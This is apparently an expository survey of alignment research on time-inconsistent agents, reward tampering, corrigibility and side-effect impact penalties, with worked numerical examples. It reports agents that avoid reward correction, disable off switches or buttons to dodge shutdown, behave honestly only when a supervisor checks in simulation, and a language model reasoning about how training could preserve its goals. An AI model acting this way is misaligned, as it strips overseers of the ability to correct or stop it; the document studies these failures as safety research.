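In the barging environment, an accident can happen only once and the episode ends soon afterwards, but a recommender may serve the same user for years. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of accidentally changing the delicate state. The chance of at least one such change within $n$ steps is then $1 - 0.9^n$, or 41% for five steps and 65% for ten.

The agent has no reason to reverse these changes, because it gains nothing from either causing an accident or repairing one. A change therefore lasts until something else undoes it, and the agent's behaviour can prevent that.

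*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can, at each step, expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old views as soon as the system does nothing. With his old views, he would want the system never to show him such content, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so.

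A system that judges every action by Bob's current preferences does nothing while he holds his old views. After one accidental exposure to conspiracy theories, it judges by his new preferences and shows him more, which keeps him from recovering. If the chance of accidental exposure is 10% per step, Bob has a 65% chance of ending up in this state within ten steps, even though the system never had an incentive to put him there.

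Asking Bob again would not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not get someone out of such a state, because the person may say they prefer to stay in it. The example is invented, and real opinions rarely flip so completely, but the mechanism requires only that people tend to approve of the views they currently hold.

### Objectives that disagree with one another

Resetting the objective at each step also means that the agent pursues different things at different times. At the first decision in the barging environment, the short way is worth 0 and the long path is worth 1. If an accident then puts the person in the river, the short way is worth 10 under the next objective. At the second step, the agent would have taken the long path under the first objective, but it takes the short way under the second. This conflict between what an agent prefers now and what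 it will prefer later is called time-inconsistency.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works through a numerical example of this problem using a familiar case, gym membership. Before joining, an agent values joining and then exercising at 1, joining and then going home at −1, and going straight home at 0. After joining, it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. Its values change because of how it discounts the future, but it faces the same choice as an agent whose objective resets.

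If the agent doesn't anticipate the switch, it joins and then goes home, which is the outcome it originally ranked last. If it does anticipate the switch, it doesn't join. Anticipating the switch also gives it a reason to control its later behaviour, so it would accept a loss of up to 1 for a way to make itself exercise.

A path-specific agent that holds the delicate state fixed does not have this reason, provided that the designers have implemented the objective correctly, which requires giving the fixed value to the policy assigned to its later actions too. In the barging case, the later self in the evaluation then sees the person on the path and takes the long path. The present objective also favors the long path, so the agent has nothing to correct.

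A programmer could easily let the later policy read the person's real position instead. If the agent barged, its later self would then try the short way and earn 0, because in the evaluation the person still blocks it. The agent would gain 1 by leaving the person where they are. Here that is harmless, even welcome, since it breaks the tie in favour of not barging. But the agent again has an incentive to control the delicate state, this time by preserving it, because that state affects its own next decision.

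### Judging the future by the current reward function

Preserving the delicate state is less desirable when people need to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where the delicate state is the agent's own reward function. Users may want to correct that function, and the agent may be able to alter it or avoid the correction.

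Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step t. A standard agent maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so it gains by changing Θ into something easier to satisfy. In current-reward-function optimization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, the agent at step k maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

where m is the last step. It judges the whole future by the function it has now, which means that it gets no credit for future rewards under an easier function. At step k + 1 it does the same with $\Theta_{k+1}$. If the function has changed in the meantime, the agent pursues a different goal.

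Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

$$\Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{(diamonds in the goal area)} + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{(rocks in the goal area)}$$

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. If the agent steps onto the user's square, the user corrects both values. The grid also has one square for each value, and stepping onto it flips that value's sign. The agent can accept the correction, walk around the user, or tamper with the values itself.

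A standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. A current-reward-function agent's behavior depends on whether it accounts for time-inconsistency when it plans.

### The planner that considers time-inconsistency

A diagram with a single agent cannot represent this planner, because its actions at different steps serve different reward functions. Everitt and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own utility. In simplified form, for two decisions:

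```
Θ1 ──> A1 ──> Θ2 ──> A2 ──> S3 ──> reward under Θ1  (agent 1)
       │             ^      ^│
       └────> S2 ────┴──────┘└───> reward under Θ2  (agent 2)
```

Agent 1 chooses $A_1$ and agent 2 chooses $A_2$. The drawing leaves out the initial state, the earlier rewards, and the arrows from each reward function to the rewards it determines.

The top row shows how the incentive returns. Today's action $A_1$ affects tomorrow's reward function $\Theta_2$, which determines tomorrow's action. That action affects the final state, which agent 1 scores with $\Theta_1$. Once agent 2 is assigned a policy, these effects form a directed path from $A_1$ through $\Theta_2$ to agent 1's utility. Agent 1 may therefore have an instrumental control incentive over tomorrow's reward function, even though it always judges the future by the current one.

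In the grid, this planner walks around the user, stays off the squares that flip the values, and gathers rocks. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose that only the final state counts and that the agent can deliver either two rocks or one diamond. If it avoids the user, its later selves deliver two rocks, which $\Theta_1$ scores at +2. If it accepts the correction, they deliver a diamond, which scores −1. The planner would therefore take any detour that lowered its score by less than 3.

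To make this comparison, the planner works backwards from the last step, where it computes the best action for every state and every reward function that could be in force. It then moves back one step and, for each reward function, chooses the best action given what the agent will do later.

Everitt and colleagues show that preservation is this planner's only possible reason to influence its reward function, given three assumptions:

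- The reward function does not affect the world except through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

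They add that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice. Where one fails, the planner may have further reasons to interfere.

Forbidding particular kinds of interference may only lead the agent to interfere in another way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) assumes an agent that knows it will pursue any new goal it receives. The agent moves through a grid where it has to cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent does best by going straight to the target and refusing to shut down. If the designers penalize refusal, it makes a detour to press the button first. If they reward acceptance instead, it loops back to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

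Hudson's remedy is to score each action by the value it would have if the agent refused the update, and to add a small bonus for accepting. The agent then gains nothing by pressing the button, because its actions are already scored as if no update will interfere with them.

Some current language models reason about their later selves without being told to. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considers how its actions will affect future models, even in test environments that do not mention training. In some transcripts, it reasons that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do.

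In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seems to believe that it is protecting goals its developers intended. They warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers did not intend. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in one of its internal models, which sometimes asked to have an output excluded from training or given a negative reward. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such reasoning changes what a model does. But they make it risky to assume that a capable model will overlook how its present actions could affect its later self.

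### The planner that ignores time-inconsistency

The other planner chooses its action as if it would control all later actions and keep using $\Theta_1$. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ and leaves a single agent. No path then runs from the reward function at step 2 to agent 1's utility, so the agent gains nothing by preserving or changing that function. This result needs only the first and third assumptions above.

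In the real world the arrow remains, so once the user has corrected the reward function, the agent's next action follows the corrected version.

In the grid, this planner neither avoids the user nor touches the squares that flip the values. In the illustration above, it expects to deliver two rocks by either route, so it values both at +2 and has no reason to take the detour. Its direct route to the rocks crosses the user's square, where the user corrects the function, and the planner then gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

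The good result depends partly on that layout, because this planner neither seeks correction nor avoids it. If the user stood out of the way, the agent would walk past and keep collecting rocks.

The calculation is also simpler because the planner does not have to predict future reward functions or how it will respond to them. At each step, it finds the best plan under its current reward function and takes the first action.

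Only the planner that considers time-inconsistency has a reason to steer its later self, which it can do by protecting its reward function or restricting its future actions. The inconsistency still affects what happens when a planner leaves it out of the calculation.

### What ignoring the problem costs

One problem is wasted or contradictory work. A current-reward-function agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. A planner that ignores time-inconsistency cannot prepare for this, even when a correction is almost certain.

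The agent also fails to protect itself from damage. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent that ignores how self-modification affects its later actions is indifferent to such modifications. It may therefore replace its policy with an arbitrarily bad one, for example by damaging its own circuits. An agent that anticipates the effect and judges it by its current goals makes only harmless modifications, but it resists its designers' attempts to correct those goals.

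Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same trade-off in experiments with learning algorithms. They studied what an agent learns when something may replace its chosen action. In one grid, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random and it has trouble reaching its goal.

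| Algorithm | How it accounts for replaced actions | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes that it will take the best action at the next step | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Assumes that it will take the action its policy chooses | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the action that really occurred at the next step | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Compares whole policies by the total reward they earned | Yes | No |

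None of the four algorithms handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. An algorithm that ignores replaced actions leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it does not account for how the whisky will affect its later moves.

Designers can sometimes choose which interventions an algorithm will ignore. Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the training data recorded the agent's chosen move rather than the random move that replaced it. It would then treat the drunken stumbling as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that this is possible only when the replacement depends on the chosen action and not on other features of the policy.

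In a third environment, accounting for every intervention can be worse than ignoring them. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in either place. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 to either reward. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how the agent's policy behaves in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

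Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and were caught every time. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the algorithms that received less reward arguably preferable, because their failures reveal the faulty reward to the supervisor. All 100 training runs gave the same policies for each algorithm, but the environment has only three states.

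An agent can also ignore later changes to itself only if its predictions leave them out. Everitt and colleagues warn that optimizing for a hypothetical future may constrain how designers train the agent. Hudson similarly criticizes earlier work on interruptible agents for having to exclude the agent and the shutdown signal from the agent's model of the world. An agent that learned from what actually happened after a correction could learn that corrections change its behaviour, which would give it a reason to avoid them.

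Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two planners depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A path-specific agent with the delicate state held at its present value lets things change rather than protecting them.

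## Baselines that shift over a long episode

A path-specific agent treats the current delicate state as given at each decision, so many small changes to that state can add up to a large one. An impact penalty can limit such changes by reducing reward when the agent moves the world away from a baseline. But the baseline may also change during the episode, and some baselines include the agent's own effects almost as soon as they occur.

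### Three points of comparison

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward. At step t, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Designers can choose the baseline and the distance measure separately. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states, and attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn other rewards has changed.

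In the formulas below, the number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. Doing nothing means taking an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

| Baseline | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s'_t = s_0$ | The world as it was when the episode began |
| Inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$ | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the episode began |
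| Stepwise inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action |

Krakovna and colleagues credit the stepwise version to Alexander Turner and coauthors.

### The matching choices in path-specific objectives

The three sources of a default for a path-specific objective correspond roughly to these baselines. Farquhar and colleagues give each one a formula for $\bar z_{t+n}$, the value that the evaluation uses for the delicate state n steps after the decision:

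| Rule | Formula | Closest penalty baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | $\bar z_{t+n} = z_t$ | Starting state, but moved up to the present |
| State baseline (an assumed natural evolution) | $\bar z_{t+n} \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | Inaction, if the assumed evolution is what would happen without the agent |
| Policy baseline (a trusted default policy) | $\bar z_{t+n} \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | Inaction, if the trusted policy does nothing |

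The match is inexact because all three rules restart from the present state at every decision. A policy baseline that does nothing is therefore an inaction baseline whose starting point keeps moving forward. Like the stepwise baseline, it takes as given everything that happened before the last action.

The fixed-state rule has two versions. The formula in the table uses the delicate state's present value. Elsewhere in the same paper, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using its value at the start of the episode, and their recommender experiment uses the users' initial preferences. This second version does correspond to the starting-state baseline.

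Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep the real state near the baseline.

### Two points a step for twenty steps

Suppose a recommender shifts a user's score on a preference scale by 2 points at every step. The score starts at 0, the episode lasts 20 steps, and nothing else moves the score.

| After step | Score | Gap from inaction baseline | Gap from stepwise baseline | Present value used by a fixed-state objective |
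|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 40 |

If the designers tolerate a gap of up to 3 points, the inaction baseline shows a violation at step two. The stepwise baseline never does, because at each step it compares the score with what it would have been without the latest 2 points. The starting-state baseline gives the same result as the inaction baseline here, but only because the score would have stayed at 0 without the agent.

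After step 20, a fixed-state objective that uses the present value takes the whole 40-point shift as given. It rewards posts that suit a user with a score of 40, though it doesn't reward the agent for adding 2 more points. A state or policy baseline would do the same if its forecast held the score at 40.

A fixed-state objective that uses the starting value would still evaluate posts as if the user's score were 0, even though it had shifted by 40 points. The agent could not gain from the shift, but it would be choosing posts based on outdated preferences. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the starting value only where designers expect little change.

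The comparison changes if the designers add up the penalties instead of setting a tolerance. With $\beta = 1$, the stepwise penalties total 20 × 2 = 40, so this baseline does penalize the full shift. But it penalizes each 2-point change only once, so an agent that gains more than 2 from each change will keep making them.

The inaction penalties come to 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420, because each change counts again at every later step. A 2-point shift at the first step adds 40 points of penalty over the episode, while the same shift at the last step adds only 2. The inaction baseline therefore discourages early changes much more than late ones. It also rewards the agent for reversing a change, since each reversal lowers the penalty by 2 points at every remaining step.

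### Changes the agent did not cause

Now suppose the user's score would rise by 1 point a step without the recommender, perhaps because of conversations with friends. With a starting-state baseline, a recommender that does nothing ends with a gap of 20 points. It can close the gap by pushing the user's preferences down by 1 point a step, which is the kind of deliberate influence the designers wanted to prevent. With an inaction baseline, a recommender that does nothing has a gap of 0 throughout.

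Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour "interference" and test for it in a small grid modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, so even a tiny penalty can determine which route it follows.

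Agents with a starting-state baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference. They took the sushi off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten it. Agents with either of the other baselines scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the starting-state penalty made behaviour worse.

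A cruder distance measure, based solely on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, did not cause interference, but only because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give interference a formal definition. They set the task reward to zero, which leaves only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. If $W_\pi(s_0)$ is the total that a policy $\pi$ then earns from the starting state, and $\pi'$ is the baseline policy, an interference incentive exists when some policy satisfies

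$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent with no task has something better to do than follow the default.

Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this reward made the agent take the sushi in every episode, since future tasks might need it. When the reward was limited to what an idle agent could also have achieved, the agent left the sushi alone. With a neural-network approximation, average interferences per episode fell from 0.64 to 0.05. The researchers prove that in deterministic environments, the limited reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

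Random events make the comparison with a baseline harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into a room and knock over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in that 10% of cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To express both requirements, the baseline has to describe what would have happened on this particular occasion, not an average over all occasions. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

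### An incentive to undo completed work

The inaction baseline prevents interference but can make an agent undo its own achievements, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting in their 2018 paper. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step of the 20-step episode. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

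Whether the agent offsets depends partly on the distance measure. Relative reachability led to offsetting when it counted slower access to other states as a loss. When it counted only states the agent could no longer reach, the agent left the vase off the belt. Removing the vase is reversible, so this version did not penalize it, and the agent had no reason to put the vase back. Every measure that penalized gains as well as losses produced offsetting.

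With the stepwise baseline, none of the measures led the agent to put the vase back. The agent receives a single penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty.

These experiments favour the penalties in two ways. The researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. They also tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty and environment, using a measure of the designers' true preferences that would not exist in a real application. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. For example, an agent put the vase back even with the best of eight penalty weights.

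### A comparison world that drifts away

An inaction baseline also becomes harder to estimate as the episode goes on. For a recommender that has served someone for five years, the baseline is what that person would be like after five years without it. The designers can't observe this, and they may have data on very few similar people who never used the service. Farquhar and colleagues criticize an earlier method, which swaps learners between environments, on related grounds. They object that the method's comparison worlds diverge instead of updating to the starting point of each new decision.

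Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that in chaotic environments, even with a good model, the penalty treats every action as a large impact, because any small action leads to a very different future. A high penalty weight then makes the agent do nothing. If the designers lower the weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because it cannot distinguish harm from the divergence that any action causes.

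The stepwise baseline has the same difficulty, since a single action can also change the future. Lindner and colleagues worry less about environments that are sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because an agent can do most jobs without taking those actions. An environment sensitive to ordinary movement would stop the agent from working at all. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because an agent that can foresee every small consequence of its actions has more to avoid.

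One remedy is to describe the world coarsely, for instance by total demand for a product instead of each customer's purchases. Lindner and colleagues point out that small disturbances can eventually alter even coarse features such as the weather. They also point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own description of the world.

Lindner and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. The comparison would be between each state's probability given the agent's actions and its probability given the default actions, averaged over disturbances from outside the agent. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that did this.

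Averaging would make the baseline more robust, but it conflicts with the requirement from the person-and-vase example. An agent could keep the person out of the room and then break the vase itself in a random 10% of episodes. The probability of a broken vase would be the same as under the default, so comparing the two probabilities would show no impact.

### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline stays close to the real world, but it can miss effects that take time to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. The baseline then contains a broken vase too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

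Inaction rollouts are the usual remedy. After each action, a model simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the state the action produced and the other from the stepwise baseline state. Any difference between the two futures is therefore due to the latest action.

If $V(s)$ is the value of a state on whatever scale the designers have chosen, Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 formula gives a rollout from state $s_t$ the value

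$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V(s_{t+k}^{(t)})$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, which gives later states less weight. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1, a broken vase is worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent puts a vase on a belt, where it will break two steps later. The rollout from the present state is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The baseline rollout, in which the vase stays intact, is worth 1. The agent is therefore penalized immediately for a difference of 0.81, whereas comparing the two present states directly would give a difference of 0.

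The discount limits how far ahead this works. If the vase took 20 steps to break, the difference would be only $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12. Turner and coauthors' version compares the two futures at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

### When undoing an effect is right

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments favoured the stepwise baseline, but by 2020 they were recommending the inaction baseline. Their later paper gives an example in which rollouts are not enough. An agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

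With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty.

Suppose the penalty is 5 for the broken vase and 1 for the effort of closing the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it, so it leaves the door open. With the inaction baseline, where the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, it loses 5 if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it.

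*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious case. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. When the agent accelerates, the rollout penalizes it for the collision. After that, the collision is the default, so the agent has no incentive to brake, and the penalty may even discourage braking because it departs from the default.

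Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its present action, which they compare to evaluating a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They suggest that the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead. In the door example, an agent that already planned to close the door would then not be penalized for the vase.

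Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by their relation to the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should prevent its side effects by closing the door. Saving the vase from the belt is the goal of the task, so the agent should not put it back.

Their solution is to use the inaction baseline and design the task reward so that the agent has a reason to preserve the result. The agent could earn 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for removing it from the belt. It would then lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt, so it would leave the vase alone as long as this loss exceeded the reduction in its penalty.

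Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other side effects of the completed task.
- Many tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete. A recommender, for example, earns rewards throughout the episode.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down.

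The choice of baseline can affect whether an agent disables its off switch, even without continuing rewards. In the 2018 paper's experiments, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. Agents with a starting-state baseline never disabled it, probably because doing so was irreversible.

Krakovna's forum post considers a compromise for tasks with infrequent rewards, in which the inaction baseline would restart from the current state whenever the agent earned a reward. In the conveyor-belt example, it would restart with the vase already off the belt, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. The agent would still be penalized for the door until it reached the shop.

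This would help little with a recommender that earns a reward for every click. If the user in the earlier example clicked at every step, the baseline would restart 20 times and the gap would be 2 points each time, as with the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues propose to draw the distinction with a causal graph that shows which states follow from achieving the goal. The agent would be free to undo its effects on everything else. The graph would have to represent how the agent and its environment interact. For tasks without a distinct goal state, they suggest that causal influence diagrams could help but do not specify how.

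Preferences do not fit easily on either side of the distinction. A 40-point shift in the user's preferences is not part of the recommender's task, so this reasoning would allow the agent to reverse it. But reversing it means deliberately changing what the user now wants, and the user may object. An inaction penalty would still reward the agent for reversing the shift.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

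Both inaction baselines rely on the assumption that doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues described a counterexample in 2018, in which an agent is driving along a winding road where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

They suggest replacing inaction with a default such as following the road. That would work for a car, but an impact penalty is meant to spare designers from specifying acceptable behaviour for each new task.

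Lindner and colleagues extend the objection to any task that needs continuous control. It applies most directly to the stepwise baseline, because that baseline is defined at every step by what would happen if the agent let go of the controls. But the ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Designers could base a safe default policy on expert knowledge, but this takes time and is not always feasible. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered this an open problem that researchers had to solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

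The objection stems from a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper uses it only to filter out events that the agent did not cause, so a bad default outcome doesn't count against it. Under that approach, if someone would have died even if the agent had never existed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

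That reply works when inaction resembles the agent's absence, but it fails on the highway, because without the agent a person would probably be driving. Armstrong and Levinstein's original definition avoids this problem because its baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. But designers then have to predict who or what would have done the agent's job, which is much harder than simulating a car with no one at the wheel.

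The same choice arises in a milder form for a path-specific objective with a policy baseline. The trusted policy can take actions. For a recommender, it might choose posts at random or follow an editor's selection. The designers need to predict only the policy's effect on the delicate state.

### Paying to restrict one's own options

Some penalties also give an agent a reason to restrict its own future choices, as Stuart Armstrong shows in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its choices later. The post's current title names two baselines, but its main example uses the stepwise baseline.

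In the example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty, based on attainable utility, tracks how well the robot could do at a different task, reaching a red button. The robot earns no reward for reaching the red button, but it incurs a penalty whenever a move brings it closer to that button or further away.

The robot starts 7 squares from the red button and 8 from the blue one. The direct route passes within 3 squares of the red button and ends 7 squares from it. A 46-step detour stays between 7 and 30 squares away from it.

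Suppose the blue button is worth 4, the red button is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies their value by 0.8. The red button is then worth $0.8^n$ from n squares away. On the direct route, this value rises from $0.8^7$ to $0.8^3$ and falls back, so the penalties add up to $2(0.8^3 - 0.8^7)$, or about 0.60.

Now suppose the robot blocks itself from moving south for 14 turns, and that doing so takes no time. It needs a southward move to reach the red button, so the earliest it could get there is turn 15. It is penalized once for this delay, by $0.8^7 - 0.8^{15}$, or about 0.17. It can then walk to the blue button without further penalty, because no step before it arrives changes how soon it could reach the red one.

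| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Take the direct route | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.43 to block an action that it never planned to take. It follows the same path to the blue button with or without the block, but the penalty falls because it measures only what the robot could have done, which the block changes.

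The argument also works for the starting-state and inaction baselines. In both, the comparison robot stays 7 squares from the red button, so the real robot's penalty at each step is $|0.8^7 - 0.8^n|$. On the direct route, these penalties total about 1.04. If the robot could ensure that it always needed at least 7 turns to reach the red button, its penalty would be zero.

In *Subagents and impact measures*, the series that includes this post, Armstrong traces the inconsistency to the distance measure, not the baseline. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, so the agent can lower its penalty by removing some of those actions. A commenter on the original post thought this might sometimes be useful, because an agent might accept a narrow increase in its power instead of a general one.

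If the penalty is instead on the preference score itself, the recommender gains nothing by blocking one of its own actions, because doing so does not change a 40-point gap between the user's real score and the baseline. It can lower the penalty only by moving the score back or by changing the baseline's estimate of what the score would have been.

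## Training loops and drifting preferences in recommender experiments

Impact penalties and path-specific objectives change how an agent's decisions are scored, but the way developers train the agent can also matter. Suppose a recommender learns only from whether the user clicks on the post it has just shown, so it gets no credit for making the user easier to predict next week. If its developers run twenty copies and regularly replace the worst performers with duplicates of the best, a copy that happens to have made its users more predictable will still score well and spread.

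*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender, for example, may change who uses the service or what its existing users want. Some of these shifts are welcome. A good collision alarm changes the situations it encounters because drivers who hear it avoid crashing.

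A learner may also fail to act on an incentive that exists. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, however long it trained. A hidden incentive still exists, so a change in the training method can reveal it.

### How selection rewards long-term influence

The experiments used population-based training, which has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, each learner trains as usual, for example by reducing its prediction error at each step. After a fixed interval, the outer loop scores all the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy includes everything the original had learned, so the outer loop can spread a behaviour directly.

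The inner loop may be completely myopic, crediting each action only with its immediate reward. But a learner's score at the end of the interval also depends on how its earlier actions changed its environment. Selection therefore favours learners that changed the environment to their own advantage, even by accident.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to detect this. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. If it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 increases the expected squared error by 0.25 now and reduces it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step, where $\sigma^2$ is the first number's usual variance. The guess lowers total expected error over time if $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, but myopic training counts only the immediate increase.

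The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action:

| | Cooperated at the last step | Defected at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers still want the learner to defect, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

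Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. Learners in population-based training often failed when the population was large and the interval short. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by changing its environment, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

The problem also arises without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the total reward over each interval. This loop also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

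Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection ran after every step, so that each score covered a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner's present behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. In an example adapted from theirs, five learners all cooperate and earn 0, then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 at first, so selection copies it. But a learner that keeps defecting earns −0.5 from its second defection onwards, and within a few steps selection replaces the defectors with cooperators.

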